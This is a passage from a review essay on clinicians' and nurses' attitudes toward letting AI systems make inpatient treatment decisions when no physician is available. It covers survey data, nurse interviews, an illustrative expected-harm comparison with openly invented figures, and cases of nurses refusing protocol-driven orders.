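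Support for renewals was still far higher than the 23.5% that LaRocco and colleagues found for the easiest refills. Wording could account for much of this difference. "Can be delegated" leaves open whether a physician signs the renewal afterwards, so a respondent could easily have pictured a program that prepares the prescription. "Without requiring clinician sign-off" rules that out. The Portuguese scale also made undecided physicians choose a side, but this cannot explain the whole difference. More than 83% of the American prescribers opposed high-risk refills, so support for those could not have passed 17% even if every neutral prescriber had switched to supporting them.

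The date may matter too. In 2019, AI prescription renewal was an abstract idea. By 2026, physicians had seen chatbots give fluent but wrong answers, and Utah was running a pilot in which an AI agent renewed prescriptions for chronic conditions from a list of 192 drugs. People who like an idea in principle can turn against it once it is real or seems to threaten their jobs.

Differences between the samples are harder to assess. The Portuguese survey went to all of the country's roughly 54,450 licensed physicians, and fewer than 2% completed it. Pedro and colleagues describe the sample as representative, but their calculation shows only that it was large enough for a small margin of error, not whether enthusiasts were more likely to reply. Older doctors were more willing to delegate than younger ones. Hospital doctors were also more willing than others, so the hospital setting of the American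 survey does not explain its lower support. National differences in law, pay or medical culture might explain it, but neither survey can separate their effects from those of other differences between the samples.

A large Chinese survey makes it less likely that the date is the main reason. In *Receptiveness of physicians towards artificial intelligence-driven drug prescription*, Zhang, Qi and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,708 hospital physicians in 14 provinces between May and September 2025. They found that 78.2% expected to be ready to use drug-prescribing AI within five years. Asked where it should start, 73.7% chose cases covered by standard guidelines, 55.2% chose deciding whether to continue a current treatment, and only 1.7% answered "none". So physicians surveyed well after ChatGPT's release could still be very open to AI that prescribes drugs, at least in China.

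The difference is again in what "prescribes" means. When forced to choose, 65.8% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents cared more that an AI system preserved their autonomy as physicians than that it worked as promised. From this, Zhang and colleagues infer that most physicians prefer a system that fills in the prescription and lets them accept, change or veto it. Such a system is A2 on Liu and Liu's scale, whereas the American question was about A3 or higher. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because the forced choice was about medical AI in general.

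The Chinese physicians also did not reserve AI for minor decisions. As the best place for AI, 44.2% chose decisions that require weighing many variables, which are often the hard ones. They may want only advice on these, as at Emory, so the applications they consider useful are a poor guide to what they would delegate.

*AI Is Moving Faster Than Healthcare Can Keep Up* reports on a poll of 116 US clinicians by Sermo, a company that runs an online network for physicians. Sermo collected the responses within five hours on July 30, 2026. Asked whether AI recommendations should ever go straight to patients without physician review, 42% said review should always come first, 49% would allow exceptions in low-risk or very specific cases, and 9% would let recommendations skip review in most situations.

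Yet EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports, apparently from the same poll, that no physicians said AI should manage routine clinical decisions independently. More than half could accept a low-risk exception, but that question was about giving a patient information, which is a smaller step than managing treatment. Quoting either result alone would give a misleading picture of the group.

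### What nurses would forbid

Some nurses draw the line earlier, before AI gives any clinical advice. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Intention to Use Large Language Models Among Clinical Nurses in China*, interviewed 17 nurses from seven hospitals in Jiangsu and Shanghai between January and March 2026. Seven worked in intensive care. All knew or used chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek, so the study did not include nurses who avoid AI.

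The nurses were glad to use AI for records, handover notes, literature searches and teaching materials. They ruled it out for assessing a patient's condition, making clinical decisions, responding to emergencies, assessing risk and handling emotionally charged conversations. An experienced intensive care nurse who trains others had the longest list, adding treatment coordination, guidance on procedures and medication monitoring. He wanted a strict ban on AI at any such stage. Taken literally, his ban would rule out even recommendations on potassium doses, such as those the Dutch program made in the 2000s.

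Their reasons varied with the ward, and the same kind of task can be minor on one ward and major on another. A paediatric nurse worried about drugs for newborns, whose doses are so small that one misplaced decimal point could be disastrous. A psychiatric nurse feared that a badly worded message could provoke self-harm or violence, so he considered writing to a patient high-risk, although it would count as communication in most frameworks.

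Some nurses used the tools in ways that did not quite match what they said they would forbid. An emergency nurse called AI his "second brain" and valued it for pointing out things he might have missed, which is close to assessing a patient. Another found it useful for pulling together the key facts about complex critically ill patients. In drawing their red lines, the nurses were probably refusing to let AI have the final judgment rather than describing their practice exactly. Li and colleagues were also asking about tools that produce text, not systems that could place an order.

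The German physicians and nurses in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* considered AI systems that act, and they also distinguished administrative from clinical work. They thought an AI system could take over scheduling, documentation and coordination, but were more concerned about tasks that involved more uncertainty, risk or professional judgment. They often mentioned discharge management as a possible use. This includes administrative tasks such as booking transport home, but it could also come to include the major decision that a patient is well enough to leave.

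Two health professionals interviewed for *Bridging perspectives* thought full automation could be acceptable in some circumstances, while two others insisted that clinicians make the final decision. An AI expert in the same study suggested that radiologists would happily hand over tumour measurement because it is slow and they dislike it. Clinicians may therefore be more willing to delegate a task because it is tedious, even when errors could harm patients. A wrong tumour measurement, for example, can change a patient's cancer treatment.

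### One boundary or only one word

Across these studies, clinicians were roughly consistent about which decisions they considered minor or major only at the extremes. Nobody objected much to AI preparing paperwork, and almost nobody supported letting it start a high-risk drug on its own.

Replacing the first patient's potassium could count as either a minor or a major decision. If his kidneys are healthy, some hospitals already let a nurse do it without calling a physician, and nearly three quarters of the Chinese physicians chose guideline-covered cases like this as a starting point for prescribing AI. But it is also a new prescription, which at least 95% of the American prescribers did not support leaving to AI, and the strictest of the Chinese nurses would not want AI involved at all.

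These groups were answering questions about different amounts of autonomy, so they do not necessarily disagree about how dangerous potassium is. Support falls sharply when AI can act without a clinician's approval, and for many clinicians that approval seems to matter more than whether the decision is minor. For example, an Emory physician who distrusts AI more when a patient is deteriorating might still insist on approving a stable patient's potassium.

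The American result may also understate what clinicians would accept on a ward. "AI agents operating as prescribers" suggests software with a physician's general freedom to choose treatment. A hospital could instead let software apply its existing potassium protocol, with the kidney limit, the dose and the repeat blood test all fixed in advance. A prescriber might well reject the first arrangement but tolerate the second, because it requires little judgment from the software. None of these surveys included that comparison or named a particular drug, dose or kidney result.

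## When no physician is available

No survey seems to have asked physicians or nurses directly whether an AI system may take minor or major inpatient decisions when no physician is available. Indirect evidence suggests that clinicians who are short of help would welcome AI advice, but it does not suggest that they would let an AI system act alone. Yet waiting does the most harm when a decision is both urgent and serious, so the case for delegation may be stronger when a patient needs norepinephrine at 3 a.m. than when a patient needs potassium.

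### The closest surveys

The Chinese survey of drug-prescribing AI comes closest to this situation because it asked hospital physicians about treatment, but it defined the AI as working with a physician present. *Factors Affecting the Receptiveness of Chinese Internists and Surgeons* (Shen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) appears to be the plan for this survey. Respondents would first watch a 50-second video explaining "AI prescription", in which the AI considers the patient's details and prescribes a drug, and the prescription goes ahead automatically if the physician thinks it safe, reasonable and economical. This is human-confirmed execution (A2 on Liu and Liu's scale), so the 78.2% of Zhang and colleagues' respondents who expected to be ready for such AI within five years were probably not picturing a ward without a physician.

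Two features of the study plan could also have encouraged favourable answers and made the figure too high. The video mentioned that China's next five-year plan would promote AI, and hospital managers were to help choose the participants and would know who attended.

That survey included no nurses. Kataria, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Determinants of AI Adoption in Healthcare*, surveyed 116 doctors and 140 nurses at a large hospital in northern India. Most of the nurses worked on wards. But the questions about what AI could do covered diagnosis, drug doses and triage (deciding which patients to treat first) for doctors, and monitoring, documentation, nutrition and robotic caregiving for nurses. The results therefore do not show whether nurses are more or less willing than doctors to let AI decide on a treatment.

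Asked "Can AI be used for calculating drug dosing?", 53% of the doctors answered "likely" or "very likely". For triage, only 26% did, and 48% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Triage matters most when there are too few doctors to see everyone at once, yet it was the use these doctors favoured least. The questions did not specify whether the AI would advise or act, or whether a doctor was nearby.

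### What the AI would replace

If a physician is free, the alternative to the AI's decision is the physician's, but otherwise it is a wait, a phone call to a physician, or a nurse acting under a standing order. These three differ a great deal, and which of them is realistic depends on the decision.

The first patient's potassium of 3.1 mmol/L would probably do little harm over a few hours if he has no heart disease, and a nurse may be able to replace it under a standing order without waiting. The second patient's tablet is not due until 6 a.m., and giving it a few hours late would usually matter little. The third patient, with a systolic pressure of 78, cannot safely wait, and an ordinary ward is unlikely to have a standing order for norepinephrine. His best alternative is a physician the nurse can reach by telephone.

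A remote physician has the authority to approve the order but depends on information from the nurse and the monitors. It may also be hard to disagree with an AI system from a distance. *Artificial Intelligence in Prehospital Tele-Emergency Medicine* surveyed attitudes to AI in a service where physicians support emergency care remotely. Participants warned that physicians might avoid contradicting the AI for fear of legal consequences if they were wrong. A physician woken at home to approve a prepared order could feel the same pressure and approve it without much thought.

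The choice is between the AI and doing nothing only if all these alternatives fail. That probably happens less often than the phrase "no physician available" suggests, though a ward could plausibly have one nurse, no standing order and no answer by telephone.

### Comparing the expected harm

Expected harm is the chance that something goes wrong multiplied by how bad it would be. Letting the AI act causes less expected harm than the alternative if:

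p₁ × h₁ < d + p₂ × h₂

Here p₁ is the chance that the AI's decision is wrong, and h₁ is the average harm when it is. p₂ and h₂ are the same quantities for the alternative decision, and d is the harm from waiting for it.

The table shows two of the 3 a.m. decisions, with harm scored from 0 (none) to 100 (death). All the figures are invented.

| Decision and alternative | AI acts now | Harm from waiting | Mistakes by the alternative | Total for the alternative | Less harm |
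|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potassium: wait three hours for a physician | 1% × 10 = 0.10 | 0.05 | 1% × 10 = 0.10 | 0.15 | AI |
| Potassium: nurse acts now under a standing order | 1% × 10 = 0.10 | 0 | 0.5% × 10 = 0.05 | 0.05 | Nurse |
| Norepinephrine: wait an hour for a physician | 10% × 40 = 4 | 6 | 5% × 40 = 2 | 8 | AI |
| Norepinephrine: reach a physician by telephone in 10 minutes | 10% × 40 = 4 | 1 | 6% × 40 = 2.4 | 3.4 | Physician |

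With these figures, the AI is ten times as likely to be wrong about norepinephrine as about potassium, and its mistakes are four times as harmful. Yet letting it act prevents far more harm with norepinephrine, because an hour's wait is so dangerous. The AI could be wrong about norepinephrine up to 20% of the time and still cause no more harm than waiting. For potassium, the limit is 1.5%, because waiting does the patient so little harm.

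This is a problem for the idea that hospitals should start by delegating minor decisions. Minor decisions are safer to delegate, but there is less to gain, and a standing order may work as well. Yet clinicians at Emory trusted AI advice less once a patient was deteriorating, which is when delegation could help more. They may well be right that the AI makes more mistakes with sicker patients, but someone could agree and still prefer an immediate, less reliable decision to a better one that comes too late.

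The result also depends heavily on the alternative to the AI. In the invented example, a physician who answers the telephone within ten minutes does better than the AI, even though the call takes time and the physician cannot see the patient. A hospital that wants to protect patients like the third one might therefore do better to pay for reliable telephone cover.

An AI system's mistakes may also be worse than a physician's. If nobody checks the third patient until morning, a mistaken order could run for hours. If the harm from a wrong norepinephrine decision by the AI were 80 instead of 40, the AI would no longer have an advantage over an hour's wait. A software fault could recur on every ward that uses the system, whereas a tired resident's mistake usually affects one patient.

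The inequality also gives equal weight to a death caused by a wrong order and a death caused by waiting. Many clinicians may disagree, because they feel more responsible for harm they cause than for harm they fail to prevent. Someone with that view could accept every figure in the table and still want the AI to keep calling for a physician instead of starting the drug.

### An argument for delegation

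The case for letting an AI system decide when no physician can rests on four premises:

1. Delay harms the patient.
2. The AI decides such cases at least as well as the care otherwise on offer.
3. Staff or other safeguards can catch its errors before they do serious harm.
4. Someone answers for the harm it causes.

The argument also assumes that a physician's control over treatment is not valuable for its own sake. Funer and Wiesing (2024) argue similarly that physicians' freedom to decide deserves protection only where it serves patients better than the alternatives. If they are right, an absent physician's authority is a weak reason to make a patient wait. A clinician who thinks patients are owed a human decision will reject the argument even if all four premises are true.

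Delay clearly harms some patients. *We Don't Want to Cry Wolf* reports a link between late rapid response calls and higher mortality, but that link does not show how many deaths an earlier decision would have prevented. Some patients deteriorate in ways that are hard to spot, so they may get a late call and also be more likely to die whatever the staff do.

The Brazilian study of cardiac arrests found similar results by day and night, which is compatible with night being less dangerous if skilled help still arrives. However, the study had too few survivors to be conclusive.

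Some of the harmful delay also happens before there is a decision to make. On the Kenyan wards, for example, relatives were sometimes the first to notice that a patient was getting worse. An AI system cannot respond to a blood pressure that nobody has measured. The first premise is therefore plausible for the third patient, whose readings are already in the system, but weak for the other two.

An AI system doesn't have to decide as well as a rested specialist at the bedside to be good enough here, because the alternative might be a trainee who is covering six specialties and barely knows the patient, or nobody at all for two hours.

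In *Human-supervised, large language model-based clinical decision support aligned to national newborn protocols*, Kuria, Kamau and colleagues (2026) tested AI advice where senior help is scarce. Their system, AIFYA, ran on tablets in public hospitals in Bungoma County, Kenya, from September 2024 to June 2025. It combined a version of GPT-4 with the national protocols for newborn care. Staff entered the baby's details and received a list of recommendations, each linked to the relevant protocol page. They had to acknowledge, change or reject every recommendation before moving on, so AIFYA took no independent decisions.

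Two newborn specialists each reviewed its recommendations in 118 cases, and a third settled their disagreements:

| | All 118 cases | 40 cases with complex doses or fluids |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 (75%) | 30 (75%) |
| Safe, but incomplete or not the best choice | 18 (15%) | 6 (15%) |
| Potentially unsafe or contrary to the guidelines | 12 (10%) | 4 (10%) |

If AIFYA had been able to act alone, its design would not have required anyone to review those 12 recommendations first. Checking its sources would not have been enough to catch them all, because 96% of its citations were correct, and a recommendation that cited the right page could still be wrong for the baby.

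Current models are much better than GPT-4, so a system built today would probably make fewer errors. Errors in unusual patients, to whom the ordinary rule does not quite apply, may be harder to eliminate. Most of the disagreements over complex doses arose from adjusting for weight in extremely premature babies, and the potassium case, which involved a patient with failing kidneys, is similar.

The study does not test the second premise directly, because the reviewers did not score what staff would have done without AIFYA. AIFYA would have been no worse than staff if they too would have made a potentially unsafe choice in 10% of these cases, but much worse if their figure was 3%. Staff followed the protocols more closely as the study went on, but Kuria and colleagues could not attribute this to the system without a control group.

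The researchers also chose cases with complete information, but some of that information may be missing at night. The reviewers knew the recommendations came from an AI. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Developing a Future‐Ready Nursing Workforce*, a systematic review, warns against treating success on written cases, in prototypes or at a single site as proof that a system can safely decide alone in routine care. A fair test of the premise would compare the AI's orders with what the night staff do for similar patients and measure how long each takes.

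How a hospital sets up an AI system affects whether anyone can catch its errors and who answers for them. But the physician's absence, which makes delegation attractive, also removes the person most able to correct a mistake. *Human Nurses*, a news story from UNB, describes a nurse in Nevada who realised that the fluid required after an AI alert could harm a dialysis patient. The nurse was told to follow the protocol until a nearby doctor stepped in, but at 3 a.m. there may be no doctor nearby to do so.

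### The staffing objection

Physicians are often unavailable because a hospital has chosen to employ too few of them, and delegating decisions to AI could make that choice easier. If the hospital in Taunton had owned a system that could order treatment at night, its managers might have hired fewer than the 17 doctors they recruited.

The worry that hospitals will use AI to cut posts is plausible. In the survey by Theilen and colleagues, 80.1% of respondents thought AI decision support could reduce physicians' workload. A hospital can use the time saved to give patients more attention, or it can cut posts.

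The objection also exposes a weakness in the expected-harm comparison, which takes the length of the wait as given. If a hospital cuts its night staff, waits get longer and cause more harm, so the AI compares better with waiting even though it has not improved. The hospital could then use the comparison to justify delegating decisions to the AI on wards that its own cuts had made unsafe.

Supporters of delegation can reply that the patient with a systolic pressure of 78 needs treatment tonight, whoever is to blame for the rota. Refusing him a helpful decision does not bring a physician any sooner. Hospitals that have tried to staff their nights properly still have gaps, because two emergencies can happen at once or someone can fall ill. Taunton had a night with no doctor on duty even after its recruitment drive.

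Many places also cannot simply hire more people. *AI Interventions to Alleviate Healthcare Shortages and Enhance Work Conditions* (Bienefeld, Keller and Grote, 2025) cites a World Health Organization projection of a global shortage of 18 million health workers by 2030. The reply is much stronger for a rural hospital that cannot find doctors than for a wealthy one that could pay for another resident or a telephone service.

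The objection is a reason to stop hospitals from using delegation as a substitute for staff, but even in the wealthy hospital it does not show that tonight's patient is better off waiting. A hospital could record every decision the AI takes alone as a failure of physician cover, and review its night staffing if the number rises. This would at least make the effect of missing physicians visible, though it would not stop a hospital that was determined to save money.

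### What clinicians say about AI when help is scarce

Six studies of other questions give some idea of how shortages affect clinicians' views. All concern decision support or tools that staff would use themselves. In several, staff who would otherwise have to wait for a senior colleague liked the idea of asking an AI instead.

Bienefeld and colleagues observed 30 shifts in six intensive care units, involving about 559 nurses and physicians, and interviewed 12 people who led the units or their staff. One interviewee, a head of nurse education, described nurses who can clearly see that a patient needs a drug but are not allowed to give it without a physician's decision. This person wanted nurses to be able to check with an AI "and have the competence to act" instead of waiting.

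That remark is an argument for giving nurses more authority, with an AI to advise them, rather than for letting the AI decide. The nurse would still judge whether the drug was right for the patient, much as nurses do under a standing order. Bienefeld and colleagues think this would require major changes to nurses' education, roles and responsibilities. The remark also came from one person, and the researchers observed only morning shifts, when physicians are usually less scarce than at night.

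Some British prescribers also saw AI as a way to avoid waiting for a senior clinician. Cooper, Haroon and colleagues (2025), in *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, interviewed 20 professionals, mostly general practitioners, about a planned tool that would compare treatments for patients with several long-term conditions. Four of the seven less independent prescribers, such as trainee GPs, nurses and pharmacists, expected to use the tool as an alternative to asking a senior clinician. One nurse said that practice nurses often work alone and have no time to wait outside a GP's door. She thought hospital nurses were better off because they have a team around them, although they have less of that support at night.

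Five of the 13 qualified GPs and geriatricians expected to use the AI tool differently from junior staff. One geriatrician thought that an experienced GP could sometimes bypass its advice, whereas a junior would need to go through each step. One GP feared that a physician associate might miss an important question when taking the patient's history, leaving the AI with incomplete information. This worry applies even more to a system acting alone, because it depends on what the staff present have noticed and recorded. Sixteen of the 20 participants insisted that an experienced clinician and an informed patient oversee any decision the AI advises.

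Physicians at a large private hospital in São Paulo, Brazil, were also warier of AI when non-physicians used it. Giavina-Bianchi, Amaro and Machado (2024), in *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, surveyed the hospital's medical staff in August and September 2022. Of those who answered, 85.4% favoured physicians using AI to help manage diseases, but only 52.1% favoured nurses, physiotherapists and other hospital staff using it for diagnosis or management. About 64% of women and 44% of men supported its use by these other staff.

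Physicians may doubt that nurses could recognise bad AI advice, or they may be protecting their own role; the Brazilian survey's results fit either explanation. Either way, the result is a problem for the proposal from intensive care, because a nurse with an AI adviser is one of the more obvious ways to cover a ward at night. The survey did not mention nights or absent physicians, and only 2.4% of those invited took part. The 47.9% who did not approve included neutral respondents.

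Asked what should happen if a physician and an AI disagreed, 67.9% of these physicians wanted a third opinion. They again assumed that colleagues would be available, but the nurse on the surgical ward in the 3 a.m. example cannot get even a second opinion.

*Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence* (Amann, Vayena and colleagues, 2023) is the study that links AI most directly to night work, but it is now mainly of historical interest. It is based on interviews with stroke survivors, relatives and 14 professionals in Germany and Switzerland between September 2019 and February 2020. The professionals included seven physicians but no nurses. Participants suggested that AI could act as a clinician's "right hand" in intensive care, on overnight shifts or when staff were short, and that it could give less experienced clinicians a second opinion.

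In this role the AI would still advise, but the clinician would have to actively reject its recommendation. This goes slightly beyond ordinary decision support, and participants warned that clinicians might be less likely to challenge it. Nine of the 14 professionals also described a fully autonomous role for AI, but few participants in the study as a whole thought this realistic in the near future. They were judging how likely it was rather than whether they would accept it, years before current systems existed. Their doubts about feasibility are out of date, but the idea of using AI to support an inexperienced doctor at night is still relevant.

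The Chinese physicians who used medical AI most were much more likely to be optimistic about drug-prescribing AI. In Kenya, staff had used an AI system called AIFYA in hospitals with few resources. Of the 33 who answered Kuria and colleagues' survey at the end of the study, about nine in ten found it useful, but 79% still rated human oversight of its recommendations as very or extremely important, and about half named over-dependence as their main concern.

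But the survey asked the Kenyan staff about human oversight, which did not have to come from a physician. In these hospitals it often came from the respondents themselves. Of the 33, 11 were nurses, nine were clinical officers, who diagnose and treat patients without being doctors, and only four were medical officers, the survey's category for doctors. They might therefore accept treatment without a physician's approval as long as a nurse or clinical officer could refuse it. The survey did not ask what they would want if none of these staff were free.

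The Chinese nurses who ruled AI out of emergency response were stricter. One told Li and colleagues that AI "cannot take responsibility for me". Their rule would bar AI from deciding on the third patient's norepinephrine, the decision where delay would do the most harm. But the nurses did not have to say whether they would keep to that rule if they were with a patient and no doctor was coming.

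## Nurses: carrying out, questioning or refusing an AI's decision

An AI system on an ordinary ward usually cannot treat a patient by itself, even when no doctor is coming. It can order potassium, but a nurse has to fetch the bag, connect it and set the pump. The nurse is therefore the last person who can stop a wrong order, and at night may be the only one. In interviews and surveys, nurses say they want to keep the power to question or refuse orders. No study seems to have tested how well they would use that power when the order came from an AI and no physician was free.

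### The only human check

Under bounded delegated action (A3 on Liu and Liu's scale), the AI writes the order instead of a physician, but a nurse is still involved. If the order arrives at 3 a.m., she can't assume, as she could with a physician's order, that someone with the authority to prescribe has thought about this patient. She also has no prescriber to phone if something looks odd.

The nurse can check some decisions better than others. Before giving the first patient potassium, she can ask when he last passed urine and whether his drip already contains potassium. The system may lack this information if nobody recorded it. Her check is weaker for the third patient's norepinephrine, which is the more dangerous decision. She might notice a swelling abdomen or blood in a drain, but ward nurses rarely give this drug, so she probably has little basis for judging the starting rate.

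If the system decides to withhold the second patient's tablet, the nurse carries out the decision by doing nothing, so she has less reason to stop and think about it than if she had a bag to hang.

Refusing can also be unsafe. The nurse can decline to start norepinephrine but has no authority to order another treatment, so a mistaken refusal could harm the third patient as much as a mistaken order. A nurse with dozens of patients may not have time to check anything properly.

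### The fluid order that Adam Hart refused

The Nevada nurse who objected to giving fluid to a dialysis patient was Adam Hart, and his case shows how such a check can work. Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes it in detail. A few years ago, Hart was helping in the emergency department of St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson when an elderly woman arrived with dangerously low blood pressure. Five things then happened:

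| Who or what | Part in the case |
|---|---|
| The AI alert | Flagged possible sepsis |
| The hospital's protocol | Called for a large dose of intravenous fluid at once |
| The charge nurse, who was supervising | Told Hart to start the fluid, and told him again after he objected |
| Hart | Examined the woman, saw a dialysis catheter below her collarbone, warned that the fluid could end up in her lungs, and refused |
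| A physician | Overheard the argument, stepped in and changed the treatment |

Accounts differ on the new treatment. Scientific American reports that the physician ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid, while This Is Tucson reports a slow infusion of fluid. (The physician may of course have ordered both.)

The alert may have been correct; neither account mentions whether the woman had sepsis. The danger arose because the charge nurse insisted on a standard protocol that the patient's kidneys could not cope with, and a more accurate sepsis alert would not have prevented that. The software only gave information, but the protocol and the charge nurse made the arrangement close to A3, in which treatment follows from the software's output unless somebody objects.

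A system with authority to order fluid might have done better, because its designers could exclude dialysis patients, just as some potassium protocols exclude patients with poor kidney function. But Hart found out about the dialysis by looking at the patient, while the system would need it to be in her records, and the records of a patient who has just arrived may not show it.

Hart also had a physician within earshot. Without one, he would have been stuck in a dispute with his supervisor, and a less experienced nurse might have given in. The story comes mostly from him, and nobody can know whether the fluid would have harmed the woman. The hospital would not comment on the case, but said it regards AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgment.

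Hospital rules can make refusal harder. Healthcare Brew's *Why nurses are protesting AI* (2024) cites a Wall Street Journal report that nurses at UC Davis Medical Center in California could not question the results of a sepsis model without a doctor's approval. If no doctor were available, a nurse would have to accept the result or break the rule.

Sepsis software can also protect patients from unnecessary treatment. According to an article from the University of California, every emergency patient could once be put through the full sepsis protocol, including repeated fluids, but an AI model now helps staff rule out those who are not at serious risk.

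### The limits that intensive care nurses set

Hart was reacting to a real patient, whereas *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement, Professional Accountability* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports what nurses said they would do in imagined cases. The researchers held seven online focus groups with 38 intensive care nurses from two Istanbul hospitals between April and June 2026. The nurses' average age was 28, and 35 of them (92%) had rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care.

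Each group discussed five scenarios:

- an AI system helping with a clinical decision
- a robot providing care
- a question of authority within the team
- a future intensive care unit with AI and robots
- an AI recommendation that was persuasive but misleading

The nurses treated an AI recommendation as a reason to check the patient. One would check that the monitor reading was right and then reassess whether the patient needed the treatment. Another pointed out that nurses already question doctors' orders, so they would question an AI's too. A third worried that the system would draw her attention to something minor while a patient's circulation was failing.

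The nurses set firmer limits on robots. One nurse said a robot should not give drugs at all for now, though he might allow it under his supervision if the technology improved. Another would not let a robot into a patient's room without him. A third would not trust AI with children, because even a small mistake could kill a child. But they welcomed help with calculating doses, documentation, transport and heavy physical work, as long as they stayed in control.

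Keeping robots away from drugs would preserve the nurse's check, because a nurse would still have to carry out every drug order. Under that rule, an AI system could in principle write the potassium order by itself, but many of these nurses would probably still object. One wanted the system to ask before acting so that she could approve or refuse, which is human-confirmed execution (A2). Sengul and colleagues conclude that the nurses opposed giving technology the authority to make decisions but did not oppose the technology itself.

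None of the five scenarios centred on an absent physician, so the nurses did not have to consider whether they would keep to their limits if the wait for one was long. The study also does not report how many nurses held each view, and people in a focus group may hesitate to disagree with colleagues.

Inexperience with AI probably does not fully explain nurses' caution. Alanazi, Tawfik and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Experiences With Artificial Intelligence and the Association Between Clinical Decision-Making*, interviewed 14 Egyptian intensive care nurses who said they had used AI tools. The nurses found the tools helpful for alerts and reviewing information, but worried about trust and over-reliance.

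### Why nurses intend to override alerts

A nurse's check is useful only if she tends to reject wrong outputs and accept right ones. A Romanian survey suggests that her decision also depends on other things, such as how many alerts she has already handled. In *Why Nurses Intend to Override AI Alerts*, Clej, Fizedean and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 nurses at a 1,140-bed hospital in Timișoara between January and March 2025, an unusually high 88% of those they approached. The hospital's AI tools, all of them decision support, scored patients' risk of deteriorating, reordered task lists and suggested text for notes.

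The nurses read eight short scenarios and rated how likely they were to override, dismiss or change the AI's output. In one, a risk score flags a stable patient as high-risk, and the nurse considers dismissing the alert and carrying on with her plan. Total scores could range from 8 to 40, and the average was 14.3, so most nurses did not intend to override the AI very much.

Clej and colleagues then estimated how the score varied with each of several factors while holding the others constant:

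| Factor | Difference compared | Change in override score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert fatigue (growing numb to alerts) | 5 points | +1.62 | 0.96 to 2.29 |
| Moral distress (feeling unable to do what is right) | 5 points | +1.14 | 0.43 to 1.86 |
| Psychological safety (feeling free to speak up in the team) | 5 points | −1.06 | −1.86 to −0.26 |
| Resilience | 5 points | −0.71 | −1.36 to −0.06 |
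| Mental workload | 5 points | +0.47 | 0.06 to 0.89 |
| Sleep problems | 3 points | +0.39 | 0.04 to 0.74 |
| Type of unit | Critical care instead of a ward | +1.83 | 0.13 to 3.53 |
| Shift pattern | Nights or rotating shifts instead of days | +1.27 | −0.29 to 2.84 |

These effects are modest. Together with age, sex and education, the factors explained about a third of the variation in scores. Nurses in the top third for alert fatigue averaged 18.9 and those in the bottom third averaged 9.4. This 9.5-point gap is larger than the reported correlation of 0.38 would produce (about 5.5 points), so the estimates in the table are probably a safer guide.

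Moral distress statistically accounted for about a third of the link between alert fatigue and the intention to override. The link through moral distress was weaker among nurses who felt safe speaking up. Clej and colleagues measured everything in one survey, so the direction is uncertain. Too many alerts may make nurses dismissive, or nurses who already distrust the software may find its alerts more tiring. The alert fatigue questionnaire also included a question about dismissing alerts without fully reading them. This is close to what the override scale measures, so the overlap may explain part of the link.

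Nurses on night or rotating shifts scored 16.2, compared with 13.1 for those who worked only days. After adjustment, the remaining difference could easily be due to chance, and Clej and colleagues suggest that shift work affects scores mainly through fatigue, distress and poor sleep. If so, nurses on duty when few physicians are available may be more likely to reject an AI's output for reasons unrelated to whether it is right.

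Clej and colleagues also describe 27% of the nurses as over-trusting, 41% as balanced and 32% as resistant. These labels are misleading, because the researchers sorted the nurses by fatigue, distress, workload, sleep, resilience and psychological safety, and only afterwards named the groups by their attitudes to AI. They had no record of whether the alerts were correct, so a nurse who rarely intends to override them might be showing automation bias or might work with a reliable tool.

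Frequent false alarms would give nurses a good reason to ignore alerts. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse on a rapid response team at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. Staff still had to assess each one, which took them away from patients they already knew were at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it rigorously tests its systems and leaves decisions to care teams. At UC Davis Health, a wearable sensor sent nurses alerts about changing vital signs without specifics. The hospital dropped the sensor after a trial of about a year because it had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

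Dismissing an alert is also easier than refusing an order, because care continues as before. A nurse who refuses an order leaves the patient untreated and may have to explain the decision. A nurse who often dismisses alerts might still give a drug that an AI system has ordered.

### Nurses and physicians in the same surveys

Surveys that ask doctors and nurses the same questions do not show that nurses are generally more hostile to AI. At the northern Indian hospital, Kataria and colleagues found that 74.1% of the doctors named trust in AI's accuracy as a barrier to using it, compared with 43.6% of the nurses. Nearly half the nurses (48.6%) feared losing their jobs, which no doctor mentioned in the written comments. The doctors worried more about law and ethics, which 64.7% named as a barrier.

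About 45% of the doctors and about 45% of the nurses intended to use AI in daily clinical work. Fewer (39% of the whole sample) intended to use it for clinical decisions such as diagnosis and treatment planning, and the doctors were especially reluctant. But nurses make fewer of these decisions, so the two groups may have understood the question differently. More than half the nurses also had less than five years' experience, so some of the differences may reflect age or seniority rather than profession.

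Elsevier, a publisher that also sells decision support, ran a much larger survey of 2,757 clinicians in 118 countries. TechTarget gives the sample as 692 nurses and 2,065 physicians, who answered between December 2025 and February 2026. The main comparisons come from Elsevier's press release, *Global study of clinicians by Elsevier finds nurses being left out* (2026), and its summary for nurses, *Clinician of the Future 2026* (2026):

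| | Nurses | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI for work | 41% | 57% |
| Use a clinical AI tool frequently or always (among those who use AI) | 30% | 37% |
| Believe AI will improve the quality of care in 5 to 10 years | 61% | 55% |
| Believe AI will save them time in the next 2 to 3 years | 55% | 70% |
| Believe AI enhances their autonomy | 46% | 37% |

Sources differ on how often the people in the first row use AI. Elsevier's summary says they use it "for work", its press release says "regularly", and Axios' *Nurse AI adoption lags behind doctors* says "frequently". The summary is probably right, because Elsevier's figure for all clinicians who use AI at work is 49%, exactly midway between the row's two figures. Frequent use of clinical tools is much rarer, at about 12% of all nurses and 21% of all physicians, which I calculated by multiplying the first two rows.

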